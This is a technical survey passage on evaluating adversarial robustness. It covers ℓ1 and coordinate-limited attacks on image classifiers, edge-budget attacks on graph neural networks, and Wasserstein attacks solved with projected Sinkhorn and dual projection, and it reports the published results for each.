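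The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of five of the 12 models at a budget of 12. SLIDE, B&B and ℓ1-APGD each ran once for 100 iterations. B&B starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original. ℓ1-Square is the ℓ1 version of Square Attack, and ℓ1-AutoAttack is a larger ensemble of attacks.

| Model trained against | No attack | SLIDE | B&B | ℓ1-APGD | ℓ1-Square | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
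|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, using ℓ1-APGD | 87.1 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 61.3 | 71.8 | 60.3 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 82.0 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 62.8 | 51.9 |
| ℓ2 | 91.5 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 30.2 | 52.7 | 26.9 |
| ℓ∞ | 88.7 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 28.0 | 4.9 |
| ℓ∞, with k-winners-take-all | 79.4 | 33.3 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 20.2 | 16.9 |

ℓ1-APGD was the strongest of the single-run attacks on 11 of the 12 models. Its lead over the next best was at most 1.4 points on the four models that had seen ℓ1 attacks in training, and 3.8 to 5.3 points on the other seven. B&B usually came second, but took 149 seconds for 1,000 images on a small network, compared with 27 for ℓ1-APGD and 25 for SLIDE.

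The ensemble also showed that some published figures were too high. One model trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a reported ℓ1 robust accuracy of 59.63%, which fell to 7.6% under ℓ1-AutoAttack.

### ℓ1-AutoAttack

The ℓ1 ensemble uses ℓ1 versions of the four attacks in the original AutoAttack: ℓ1-APGD on the cross-entropy loss, ℓ1-APGD on the targeted DLR loss, targeted FAB, and ℓ1-Square. It runs ℓ1-APGD five times on each loss.

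A version of the ordering problem also arises in FAB. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes how the attack treats the classifier as linear near the current image, so the boundary between two classes becomes a flat surface. It then finds two points on that surface within the image range, one closest to the current image and one closest to the original. FAB solves for both conditions at once, whereas an earlier attack, DeepFool, projected onto the surface and then clipped to the image range. The next image is a weighted average of FAB's two points, pushed slightly further to help it cross the boundary. After each success, the attack moves a tenth of the way back towards the original to look for a smaller perturbation.

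ℓ1-Square tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. The versions for other norms place each candidate on the surface of the ball and then clip it, which worked poorly for ℓ1. The new version multiplies the candidate perturbation by three before applying the exact projection. Tripling the perturbation widens the gaps between large and small changes, and the soft threshold then removes more of the small ones, which makes the result sparser.

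On 11 of the 12 models, adding FAB and ℓ1-Square lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points compared with the ten ℓ1-APGD runs alone. Croce and Hein also combined the successes of five attacks that are not in the ensemble. This combination used more than twice the computation but was never more than 0.7 points stronger than ℓ1-AutoAttack.

### When gradients mislead the attack

The remaining model uses k-winners-take-all, the activation rule that also hindered ℓ∞ attacks. It classifies 79.4% of clean images correctly, and one run of FAB reduced this only to 78.9%. ALMA, another gradient-based attack, reduced it to 74.5%, and ten times as many iterations did not help. All ten runs of ℓ1-APGD reduced accuracy to 27.2%, while ℓ1-Square reached 20.2% without gradients. The full ensemble reached 16.9%, so the gradient attacks broke some images that the random search missed. FAB does not depend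 on the scale of the logits, but it can still fail when the gradient points in the wrong direction.

Adversarial training can create the same problem without any unusual component. Tramèr and Boneh found an example in an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 0.3. Its first layer learned filters that output zero until a pixel exceeds the limit. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an ℓ∞ attack can't activate these filters. An ℓ1 attack could raise a few pixels well past 0.3, but the gradient through the filters is zero until the pixels exceed that value. The network therefore looked robust to gradient-based ℓ1 attacks but failed against gradient-free ones. Networks trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together learned similar filters, and their accuracy was only about 50% when the evaluation included gradient-free attacks.

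### Training against ℓ1 attacks

Before *Mind the Box*, adversarial training on ℓ1 attacks alone had worked poorly. One earlier attempt produced a model with robust accuracy below 8% at a budget of 12, and the best results came from training against several norms at once.

Croce and Hein reproduced the failure with SLIDE, using ten steps per attack and changing the default 1% of the coordinates per step. The model was at first robust to both SLIDE and a 100-step ℓ1-APGD attack. After about 4,000 training iterations, its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD dropped close to zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE remained high. This is catastrophic overfitting, which researchers had mainly associated with single-step attacks. Changing 5% of the coordinates per step prevented the collapse, but the final robust accuracy was only about 50%.

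Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD, using a single budget and starting with 5% of the coordinates, avoided the collapse and produced the model in the first row of the table. Its robust accuracy of 60.3% was 8.4 points above the next best. The five attacks outside the ensemble lowered it further, to 59.7%, perhaps because the model had adapted a little to the attack it trained on.

Croce and Hein suspect that an attack that updates a fixed share of coordinates produces perturbations that are all about equally sparse, so the model never learns to resist the rest of the set. Tramèr and Boneh had also seen overfitting with a fixed share, and responded by varying the share at random and taking 20 steps. Jiang, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), also blame overfitting to sparse perturbations, which they trace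 to updating only the coordinates with the largest gradients. They propose a single-step method, Fast-EG-ℓ1, and report that it avoids catastrophic overfitting.

### Evaluations in 2026

Shirian and colleagues tested how often a single run of ℓ1-APGD fails. On 1,000 images that a standard CIFAR-10 network classified correctly, one run with a budget of 4 succeeded on 96.2%, compared with 98.5% for ℓ1-AutoAttack. On a larger sample of 4,750, going from one run to five raised the success rate from 95.58% to 98.08%, which removed more than half of the failures. On an ImageNet network with a budget of 20, the same increase in runs raised the success rate from 88.71% to 92.43%. Restarts are therefore worth the extra computation for ℓ1 attacks, even on networks with no defence.

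They also attacked Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained model on the full CIFAR-10 test set. One run with a budget of 4 made the model misclassify 8.65% of the images it had classified correctly, leaving robust accuracy at about 79.5%. The earlier tests gave 70.6% for a budget of 8 and 60.3% for 12, so accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows.

Scionis and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 30 models with budgets of 12 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet. They adapted ℓ1-APGD to search for the smallest successful perturbation, adjusting the budget for each image during the run but keeping the exact projection and adaptive sparsity. They then combined it with other attacks in an ensemble. On 13 models not used to choose the combination, the ensemble found errors that ℓ1-AutoAttack missed. With 12,000 queries per image, it gave a robust accuracy 0.6 points lower on average, and 2.5 points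 lower on one ImageNet model. ℓ1-AutoAttack remains efficient, since it used fewer than 3,700 queries per image on each of these models, and the ensemble was stronger on only two of the 13 when limited to 4,000 queries.

Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks carries over poorly to ℓ1 attacks. One of the CIFAR-10 models had an accuracy of 66.5% under AutoAttack with the usual ℓ∞ limit but only 9.1% under ℓ1-AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ1-AutoAttack, with an accuracy of 52.0%, was trained on ℓ1 attacks. Its accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit was only 35.5%.

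## A total budget with a limit on each coordinate

An ℓ1 budget of 4 lets an attacker turn four coordinates from black to white and leave the rest of the image alone. A limit on each coordinate prevents this without reducing the total. Shirian and colleagues combine a budget $B$, a limit $c$ on each coordinate and the image range in one set:

$$S = \Big\{\delta:\; \sum_i|\delta_i|\le B,\quad |\delta_i|\le c,\quad 0\le x_i+\delta_i\le 1\Big\}.$$

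To spend the whole budget, the attacker must now change at least $B/c$ coordinates. With a budget of 4, that means at least 64 of the 3,072 coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image if the limit is 16/255, and at least 510 if the limit is 2/255.

At $c=1$ the limit has no effect, because the image range already stops a coordinate from moving by more than 1. If $c$ is at most $B$ divided by the number of coordinates, every coordinate can move by $c$ without exceeding the budget, so the budget has no effect and the set is an ordinary box. For a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, this happens when $c$ is at most about 0.33/255.

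### Projection and effective support

The limit $c$ and the image range both apply to individual coordinates, so together they form a box. The exact projection from the previous section still works with the room $r_i$ replaced by $\min(c, r_i)$. It still requires finding only one number, the amount $\lambda$ that it subtracts from every magnitude before clipping.

Suppose four coordinates each have the value 0.5, the total budget is 0.6, and a gradient step proposes the changes (0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3). The table compares three ways of handling a limit of 0.2 on each coordinate.

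| Method | Amount subtracted | Result | Budget spent | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the limit | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Ignore the limit, then clip to 0.2 | 0.4 | (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Project onto the joint set | 0.25 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.6 | 3.4 |

As with the image range, the joint projection gives the other coordinates the budget that the first can't use, while clipping afterwards discards it.

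Effective support, in the last column, measures how widely a perturbation spreads its change:

$$S_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i|\delta_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

If $k$ coordinates change by the same amount, the effective support is $k$. If the changes are unequal, it is less than the number of changed coordinates, because small changes add little to it. The first row has two changed coordinates but an effective support of $0.36/0.26 \approx 1.4$, since most of the budget is spent on the first coordinate. With a limit of $c$ on each coordinate, the effective support is at least the total change divided by $c$, which is 3 in the last row.

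How much the limit weakens an attack depends on the gradient. For a linear loss, the best step fills the coordinates with the largest gradients first, as Croce and Hein showed for the image range, but the limit makes each coordinate fill up sooner. If the four gradients are 5, 4, 4 and 3, the best step within the budget raises the loss by 2.9 without the limit and by 2.6 with it. The limit weakens the attack only slightly here because the second and third gradients are nearly as large as the first. It would weaken the attack much more if one coordinate had a much larger gradient than the rest.

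### Results on standard networks

Shirian and colleagues measured this effect on six networks that had not been adversarially trained. They used a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10 on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The budget was 4 for CIFAR and 20 for ImageNet.

They attacked each network with ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021). FMN looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. After each gradient step, it projects onto a norm ball, shrinking the ball if the current image fools the model and enlarging it otherwise.

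Shirian and colleagues ran each of the 18 combinations of network and attack without a coordinate limit and then with six limits, from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each combination, they selected the tightest limit that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. This limit was never above 32/255, and its median was 8/255. At the selected limits, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate. The largest change to any coordinate typically fell by 80%, and effective support nearly tripled.

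The 97% figure is partly a product of the selection rule, which excludes anything below 95%. The limits themselves are more informative, and they vary a good deal between networks. These are the results for ℓ1-APGD:

| Network | Selected limit | Success without limit | Success with limit | Rise in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 96.04% | 92.65% | 146% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8/255 | 96.91% | 93.02% | 269% |
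| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 97.48% | 93.88% | 325% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2/255 | 97.38% | 98.26% | 1,032% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 89.03% | 84.99% | 743% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 63.50% | 67.25% | 649% |

A perturbation could have a lower peak only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the total change in each successful perturbation made under the coordinate limit, then reran the attack on the same image with that total as the budget and no coordinate limit. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the median largest change was 0.063 with the limit and 0.306 without it, and effective support was 90 with the limit and 37 without it. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, effective support was 1,770 with the limit and 215 without it. ℓ1 attacks on these networks therefore concentrate their changes much more than they need to.

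Some of the retained success reflects a generous budget. When an attack succeeds on 96% of images, a weaker attack would probably succeed on many of them too. When the budgets were halved to 2 and 10, the selected limit became looser in 10 of the 18 combinations and stayed the same in the other eight, which supports this explanation. Requiring 99% of the original success instead of 95% also loosens the limit, raising the median from 8/255 to 32/255.

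Spreading the change also brought the altered images closer to the originals on two learned measures of visual similarity. With ℓ1-APGD on the ResNet-50, the median distance fell by 68% on one measure and 62% on the other. Shirian and colleagues did not test whether people find the changes harder to see.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks gave more varied results. Shirian and colleagues tested four with ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE, and the median selected limit was 64/255, eight times the median for the standard networks.

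On Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained model, a fairly tight limit of 32/255 lowered the success rate of ℓ1-APGD only slightly, from 8.65% to 8.35%. For a model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, the limit had to be looser, at 64/255, for both attacks. On two ℓ∞-trained transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5% of its successes even with a limit of 64/255.

The training may explain that last result. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks learns to resist small changes to every pixel at once, so an attacker may need large changes to a few pixels instead. Any coordinate limit at or below the one used in training keeps the attack inside the set the network has learned to resist. However, SLIDE kept its full success on the ImageNet transformer at a limit of 4/255, which does not fit this explanation. That test had only 731 images, and SLIDE's projection changed along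 with the limit.

### Enforcing the limit during the search

An evaluator could run an ordinary ℓ1 attack and clip the final perturbation to the coordinate limit. Shirian and colleagues compared this with projecting onto the set satisfying both constraints at every step, using 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ1 budget of 4 and a coordinate limit of 16/255.

| Attack | No limit | Limit enforced at every step | Clipped afterwards |
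|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 95.58% | 92.21% | 46.72% |
| FMN | 95.96% | 91.94% | 3.83% |

Both methods of enforcing the limit return permitted perturbations, but their success rates differ by 45 points for ℓ1-APGD and 88 for FMN. As in the four-coordinate example, clipping removes change from the most affected coordinates without replacing it. An attack that meets the limit at every step can move that change elsewhere and compute new gradients there.

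FMN almost always fails after clipping, probably because it keeps shrinking a successful perturbation until the image is only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Almost any further reduction then restores the correct classification. ℓ1-APGD keeps raising the loss within a fixed budget and can end well past the boundary, so some of its perturbations still cause misclassification after clipping.

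The projection also weakens the main comparison. Shirian and colleagues ran each attack's original code at $c=1$ but used the exact joint projection at every tighter limit. SLIDE's original code projects onto the ℓ1 ball and then clips to the image range, so its projection method changed along with the limit. They acknowledge that the SLIDE results don't isolate the effect of the coordinate limit. The same problem may affect FMN, whose published algorithm also projects and then clips. Croce and Hein found that exact projection made SLIDE slightly stronger, so its success rate at $c=1$ is probably a little too low, and the share of that rate it retained at tighter limits a little too high.

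### Higher success in a smaller set

Tightening the limit on each coordinate only removes allowed perturbations, so it could never help a perfect attack. On ViT-B/16, however, the success rate of ℓ1-APGD on 800 images rose from 63.50% without a limit to 78.75% with a limit of 32/255, a net gain of 122 images.

All the perturbations that succeeded under the limit also satisfy the plain ℓ1 budget, but the unlimited attack failed to find them. The network is therefore no weaker against the smaller set, and 63.50% underestimates what an attacker with the full ℓ1 budget can do. A plausible reason the unlimited attack missed them is that a large change to a few pixels moves the input far from the point where the attack computed the gradient, so the linear approximation is less accurate than for smaller changes.

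A weak unlimited attack also inflates the retained share. At a limit of 4/255, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 67.25% of images, which is 106% of its unlimited rate but only 85% of the 78.75% it reached at 32/255. If the 32/255 rate were the baseline, the 4/255 limit would no longer meet the 95% criterion.

More searching narrows the gap but does not always close it. On 700 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, one run of ℓ1-APGD did 4 points better with a per-coordinate limit of 64/255 than without one, and five runs did 2 points better. After five runs, the limited attack had succeeded on 18 images where the unlimited one had failed, and the reverse was true for four. FMN with 500 steps also did 4.7 points better with the limit.

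This suggests that giving some of the restarts a coordinate limit can strengthen an ordinary ℓ1 evaluation with little extra computation. In the ResNet-50 test, the limited and unlimited runs together broke 665 of the 700 images (95.0%), compared with 92.4% for the five unlimited runs alone. Some of that gain may come from having ten runs instead of five.

### Rewarding change in sensitive places

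*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) examines how an attack should divide its budget when each coordinate has a limit. The budget allows an average change of 4/255 per coordinate, which adds up to about 48 for a CIFAR image, four times the usual ℓ1 budget. The coordinate limits are around 12/255, so using the whole budget means changing at least about a third of the coordinates.

They drew a separate limit for each pixel from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 12/255 and a standard deviation of 2/255, cutting off the extreme tails. The three colour channels of a pixel share its limit. The random limits still form a box, because each coordinate's interval is fixed before the attack starts and changing one coordinate does not affect the range allowed for another. A control with a limit of 12/255 for every pixel had the same success rates as the random limits, 19.6% on CIFAR-10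 and 36.8% on ImageNet.

Their attack adds a reward for putting change where the model is sensitive. Before the search begins, it computes how strongly each pixel of the original image affects the true class's logit. It turns these values into importance weights $M_i$ with an average of 1, and then maximises

$$L + \lambda R, \qquad R = \frac{1}{Db}\sum_i (M_i-1)\,|\delta_i| .$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $D$ is the number of coordinates, $b$ is the average budget and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. The program uses a smooth approximation of $|\delta_i|$. Each unit of change adds 2 to the reward at a coordinate with a weight of 3 and subtracts 0.6 at one with a weight of 0.4. The reward changes the attack's objective but not the permitted set.

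Subtracting 1 from the weights is essential. Without the subtraction, changing any coordinate earns a reward, which favors larger changes everywhere. On CIFAR-10, the attack without the subtraction succeeded on 3.9% of images, compared with 10.2% for the attack with no reward and 19.6% for the full method.

Shirian and Vadaei tested their new attack on ten adversarially trained models against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR, and the Probability Margin Attack, all adapted to the same perturbation set. The new attack beat the best of the three on every model, by 2.52 points on a CIFAR-100 transformer and by 17.70 points on an ImageNet model, where the success rate rose from 37.20% to 54.90%. It put 19% to 30% of its total change into the most important tenth of the pixels, while the other three put about 11% there, close to the 10% that an even spread would give.

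The reward also helped for all four losses they tried. The table gives success rates in per cent without and with the reward, for one model per data set.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10.2 → 19.6 | 23.9 → 37.9 | 24.0 → 36.8 |
| Margin | 11.7 → 23.1 | 28.0 → 41.5 | 24.0 → 30.2 |
| DLR | 11.9 → 22.3 | 29.5 → 42.0 | 24.4 → 39.2 |
| Probability margin | 11.8 → 18.6 | 28.5 → 38.2 | 26.6 → 43.8 |

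Without the reward, replacing cross-entropy with another loss gained at most 5.6 points. Adding the reward gained between 6.2 and 17.2 points. A different loss was best on each data set.

Part of the benefit does not depend on finding the important pixels. When Shirian and Vadaei shuffled the weights at random, success on CIFAR-10 was still 14.2%, about 4 points higher than with no reward. The comparison attacks were designed mainly for ℓ∞ limits, and their sign steps change every coordinate by the same amount. Under a shared budget, almost any uneven preference among coordinates may work better than equal steps.

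ℓ1-APGD, which already concentrates its steps on the coordinates with the largest gradients, is a more demanding comparison. Adapted to the same set, it was much stronger than the new attack on all three models tested:

| Model | Adapted ℓ1-APGD | Attack with reward |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 32.55% | 17.98% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 49.19% | 32.53% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 69.00% | 36.00% |

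Shirian and Vadaei report this themselves and claim only that the reward improves attacks of the first kind. An evaluator who wants the lowest robust accuracy should start with ℓ1-APGD. Nobody has reported whether the reward also improves that attack.

The study also tested how much an exact projection matters. In its main experiments, the attack clips to the coordinate limits, then to the image range, and finally projects onto the ℓ1 ball. The result always satisfies the constraints, because the last step only shrinks changes that already fit the box, but it need not be the closest permitted point. Switching to the exact projection changed the success rate from 19.6% to 19.4% on CIFAR-10, from 37.9% to 37.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 36.8% to 37.2% on ImageNet. With 1,000 images in each CIFAR test and 500 in the ImageNet test, each difference is a net change of two images.

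The shortcut probably does so little harm because the steps are small. With a typical step of 2/255 and limits around 12/255, a coordinate can overshoot its interval only slightly before clipping brings it back. ℓ1-APGD takes much longer steps on fewer coordinates, and Croce and Hein found that exact projection mattered more there. When steps are small, enforcing the limit throughout the search matters far more than finding the exact closest point each time.

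### Edge budgets in graphs

The same kind of set appears when an attacker changes the connections, or edges, between the nodes of a graph. A graph neural network classifies nodes, such as the papers in a citation network, using their features and edges. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, let an attacker add or remove a limited number of edges.

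They give each pair of nodes a variable $s_i$, which is 1 if the attacker flips that pair and 0 otherwise. Flipping removes an existing edge or adds a missing one. With at most $\varepsilon$ flips, the attacker has to choose among a huge number of combinations, and a gradient step can't move gradually from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues therefore allow every value in between:

$$0\le s_i\le 1,\qquad \sum_i s_i\le\varepsilon .$$

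The perturbation has a total budget and a limit of 1 on each coordinate, so the projection works much as it does for images. It clips each value to [0, 1]. If the clipped values would exceed the budget, it first subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from every value, then clips. For the proposal (1.5, 0.9, 0.4, −0.2) and a budget of 2, $\mu$ is 0.15 and the result is (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0).

A graph can't contain three quarters of a flip, so the attack has to turn these values into yes-or-no decisions. Xu and colleagues treat each value as the probability of flipping that pair. They draw 20 random sets of flips and keep the most damaging one that fits the budget. In the example, the attack always flips the first pair and never the last. In about 19% of draws it also flips both of the other two, and it rejects those draws because three flips exceed the budget of 2. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional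 Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simpler rule and flips the pairs with the largest values.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on Cora and Citeseer, two standard citation networks, with a budget of 5% of the existing edges. The error rate rose from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora with a cross-entropy loss, and from 28.9% to 37.1% on Citeseer with a margin loss. A greedy attack reached 25.2% on Cora and 34.6% on Citeseer. Adversarial training with their attack reduced the error rate under attack on Cora to 22.0% without raising it on the original graph.

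In an image attack, each image has its own budget, but here all the nodes share one, so the loss also determines how the budget is divided among them. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found that cross-entropy wastes much of the budget on nodes that the network already misclassifies, so the loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. The usual margin loss excludes nodes once they are clearly misclassified, but it gives no priority to nodes near the decision boundary and may use the budget on confidently classified nodes without changing any prediction. Geisler and colleagues apply the hyperbolic tangent to the margin, which makes the loss steepest at the boundary and nearly flat far from it on either side. Their new losses could double the strength of an attack.

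The number of variables is another difficulty. PubMed, a graph with 19,717 nodes, has about 194 million pairs, and storing them all during an attack takes around 20 GB of memory. Geisler and colleagues instead work on a random block of pairs. They take gradient steps and project within the block, then swap the lowest-valued pairs for new random ones. Leaving out the other pairs does not affect the projection, because subtracting $\mu$ and clipping would keep their values at zero. On small graphs, the method does about as well as the full attack over a wide range of block sizes. It also allowed an attack on all the nodes of a graph with 2.5 million nodes under one budget.

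*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts this method to graphs in which two nodes can have several edges between them. The attack rewires edges to different nodes, so the full version needs a variable for each combination of edge and node. A smaller version samples a block of edges and a few candidate nodes for each edge. The block must contain at least as many edges as the budget allows the attacker to rewire, or the attacker could not use the whole budget.

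## A limit on moved pixel mass: Wasserstein attacks on images

A norm treats a perturbation as an unordered list of numbers, so shuffling the pixels of the original and altered images in the same way doesn't change the norm. A Wasserstein limit also depends on where the pixels are. It treats brightness as mass on a grid and limits the total mass moved, with each unit weighted by how far it moves.

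### Transport plans and the Wasserstein ball

Let $x$ and $z$ be two images with $n$ pixels and the same total mass. A transport plan $\Pi$ is an $n \times n$ table in which $\Pi_{ij} \ge 0$ is the mass that goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. Mass that stays where it is appears on the diagonal. The cost matrix $C$ contains the price $C_{ij}$ of moving one unit of mass from $i$ to $j$, usually the straight-line distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns $x$ into $z$:

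$$W(x,z)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j .$$

The Wasserstein ball around $x$ contains every image within Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of it. Researchers usually state the radius per unit of mass, as $\varepsilon = \delta/\sum_i x_i$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a tenth of the brightness can move by one pixel, or a twentieth by two.

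Take an image with a single row of four pixels, $x = (0, 1, 0, 0)$.

| Altered image | Largest change (ℓ∞) | Total change (ℓ1) | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Shifting the white pixel by one place turns one pixel from white to black and another from black to white. This change therefore has the largest possible ℓ∞ norm, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, but the lowest possible transport cost for moving all the mass. A shift of two places doubles the transport cost but leaves both norms unchanged.

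Real images behave similarly. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, shifted MNIST digits by 5%, 10% and 20% of the image's width. The average Wasserstein distance grew roughly in proportion to the shift, from 1.0 to 2.2 to 4.2, while the ℓ2 distance rose from 5.2 to 8.1 to 10.3.

However, shifting a whole picture by even one pixel requires a radius of about 1, and most of the attacks below use a radius between 0.001 and 0.5. They move a small part of the brightness to nearby pixels and leave the rest in place.

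The ball is convex, so there is always exactly one closest permitted image, but finding it is difficult. Checking whether an image satisfies a norm limit takes one pass over its pixels, while checking a Wasserstein limit requires solving a linear program for the optimal transport plan. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, the plan has 614,656 entries.

### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made the projection fast enough for PGD by solving it approximately. Let $w$ be the image that a gradient step proposes, and scale the images so that the original has a total mass of 1. The exact projection minimises $\frac12\|w-z\|_2^2$ over both the image $z$ and the plan that leads to it, with a transport cost of at most $\varepsilon$. The approximation adds an entropy term:

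$$\min_{z,\;\Pi\ge0}\;\tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2+\gamma\sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}.$$

The new term rewards plans that spread mass evenly, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. It also gives the solution a simple form:

$$\Pi_{ij}=\exp(\alpha_i+\beta_j-\lambda C_{ij}-1),\qquad z_j=w_j-\gamma\beta_j .$$

The unknowns are now one $\alpha_i$ and one $\beta_j$ for each pixel and a single price $\lambda$ for transport. For an MNIST digit, that makes 1,569 numbers. The algorithm repeats three updates until they settle:

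1. Set each $\alpha_i$ so that the mass leaving pixel $i$ adds up to $x_i$.
2. Set each $\beta_j$ so that the mass arriving at pixel $j$ equals $z_j$. This means solving $w_j-\gamma\beta_j=e^{\beta_j}\sum_i e^{\alpha_i-\lambda C_{ij}-1}$, which has a solution in terms of a standard special function, the Lambert function.
3. Adjust $\lambda$ with one step of Newton's method. The price rises if the plan costs more than the budget and falls if it costs less, but never goes below zero.

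The first two updates resemble Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until both have the required sums. Wong and colleagues therefore called their method projected Sinkhorn.

One round of updates still involves every entry of the plan. To shorten each round, the attack lets mass move only within a 5 × 5 window around each pixel, which leaves at most 25 entries per row. This restriction only rules out some plans, so any image it produces still satisfies the original limit. A round then took about 0.02 seconds. With a radius of 0.1, the attack reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%.

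### What the entropy term does to the projection

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested how close this approximation comes to the true projection. They generated two random 20 × 20 images, $a$ and $b$, at a distance of 0.797 from each other, and projected $b$ onto balls around $a$. With a radius of 0.5, the result should lie on the boundary, exactly 0.5 from $a$. With a radius of 1, $b$ is already inside the ball, so the projection should leave it unchanged.

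| Method | Distance, radius 0.5 | Rounds | Distance, radius 1 | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.500 | – | 0.797 | – |
| Sinkhorn, $\gamma=10^{-3}$ | 0.267 | 28 | 0.356 | 21 |
| Sinkhorn, $\gamma=2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.402 | 44 | 0.498 | 111 |
| Sinkhorn, $\gamma=10^{-4}$ | 0.437 | 205 | 0.555 | 197 |

Halving $\gamma$ again caused numerical failure. The two methods that Wu and colleagues propose instead gave 0.500 and 0.797.

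The entropy term causes this error because it can easily outweigh the squared-distance term, which keeps $z$ close to $w$. For a uniform grey image of 784 pixels, scaled to a total mass of 1, changing every pixel by 10% adds only about 0.000006 to the squared-distance term. With $\gamma = 10^{-3}$, spreading each pixel's mass evenly over its 5 × 5 window would improve the entropy term by about 0.003, or 500 times as much. The transport budget rules out most of that spreading, but even a small part of it outweighs the squared-distance term.

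This pulls an attack back towards the original image at every step. Wu and colleagues found that PGD with projected Sinkhorn barely reduced accuracy when its steps were small, because each projection undid the progress. Large steps could overcome the pull but made the search noisy. On 100 MNIST images with a permitted radius of 0.5, the attack's final images were only 0.11 from the originals on average.

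The entropy term probably also explains why the perturbations follow the outlines of objects, as Wong and colleagues had noticed. When every pixel spreads its mass evenly to its neighbours, the flows cancel in flat regions, but at an edge mass flows from the bright side to the dark side. Wu and colleagues reproduced the outlines in one of their own attacks by raising the entropy weight $\gamma$. With little or no entropy, their perturbations moved the mass of only a few pixels.

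### Projecting the plan instead of the image

Wu and colleagues avoid the hard projection by searching over transport plans. The attack maximises

$$L\Big(f\big(\Pi^\top\mathbf 1\big),\,y\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\ge0,\quad \Pi\mathbf 1=x,\quad \sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta .$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones, so $\Pi\mathbf 1$ gives the row sums and $\Pi^\top\mathbf 1$ gives the column sums, which are the pixels of the altered image. Computing these pixels from $\Pi$ is like adding a layer to the front of the network that sums columns, so the gradient for $\Pi_{ij}$ is the gradient for pixel $j$, and the attack needs no extra backward pass.

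After a gradient step gives a proposed table $G$, the projection finds the closest permitted plan. This plan need not give the closest permitted image, but searching over plans covers the same set of images as searching over images directly. The remaining constraints are that each row must be non-negative and sum to $x_i$, which makes it a point on a simplex, and that the total transport cost must stay within the budget.

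Projecting onto either constraint alone is easy, so Wu and colleagues first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto the two in turn. Before each projection, it removes the correction from its previous projection onto the same constraint. Without this step, the result might not be the closest permitted plan. Its convergence speed depends on the geometry of the two sets. Wu (2020) reports in the thesis version of the work, *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, that a 100 × 100 plan took a few hundred iterations before the error began to shrink at a steady rate, which was still slow.

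Their solution, dual projection, penalizes each unit of transport cost by $\lambda$, much as the ℓ1 projection penalizes each unit of change. For a fixed $\lambda$, the method subtracts $\lambda C$ from $G$ and projects each row onto its simplex independently. The rows interact only through $\lambda$, which the method finds by bisection.

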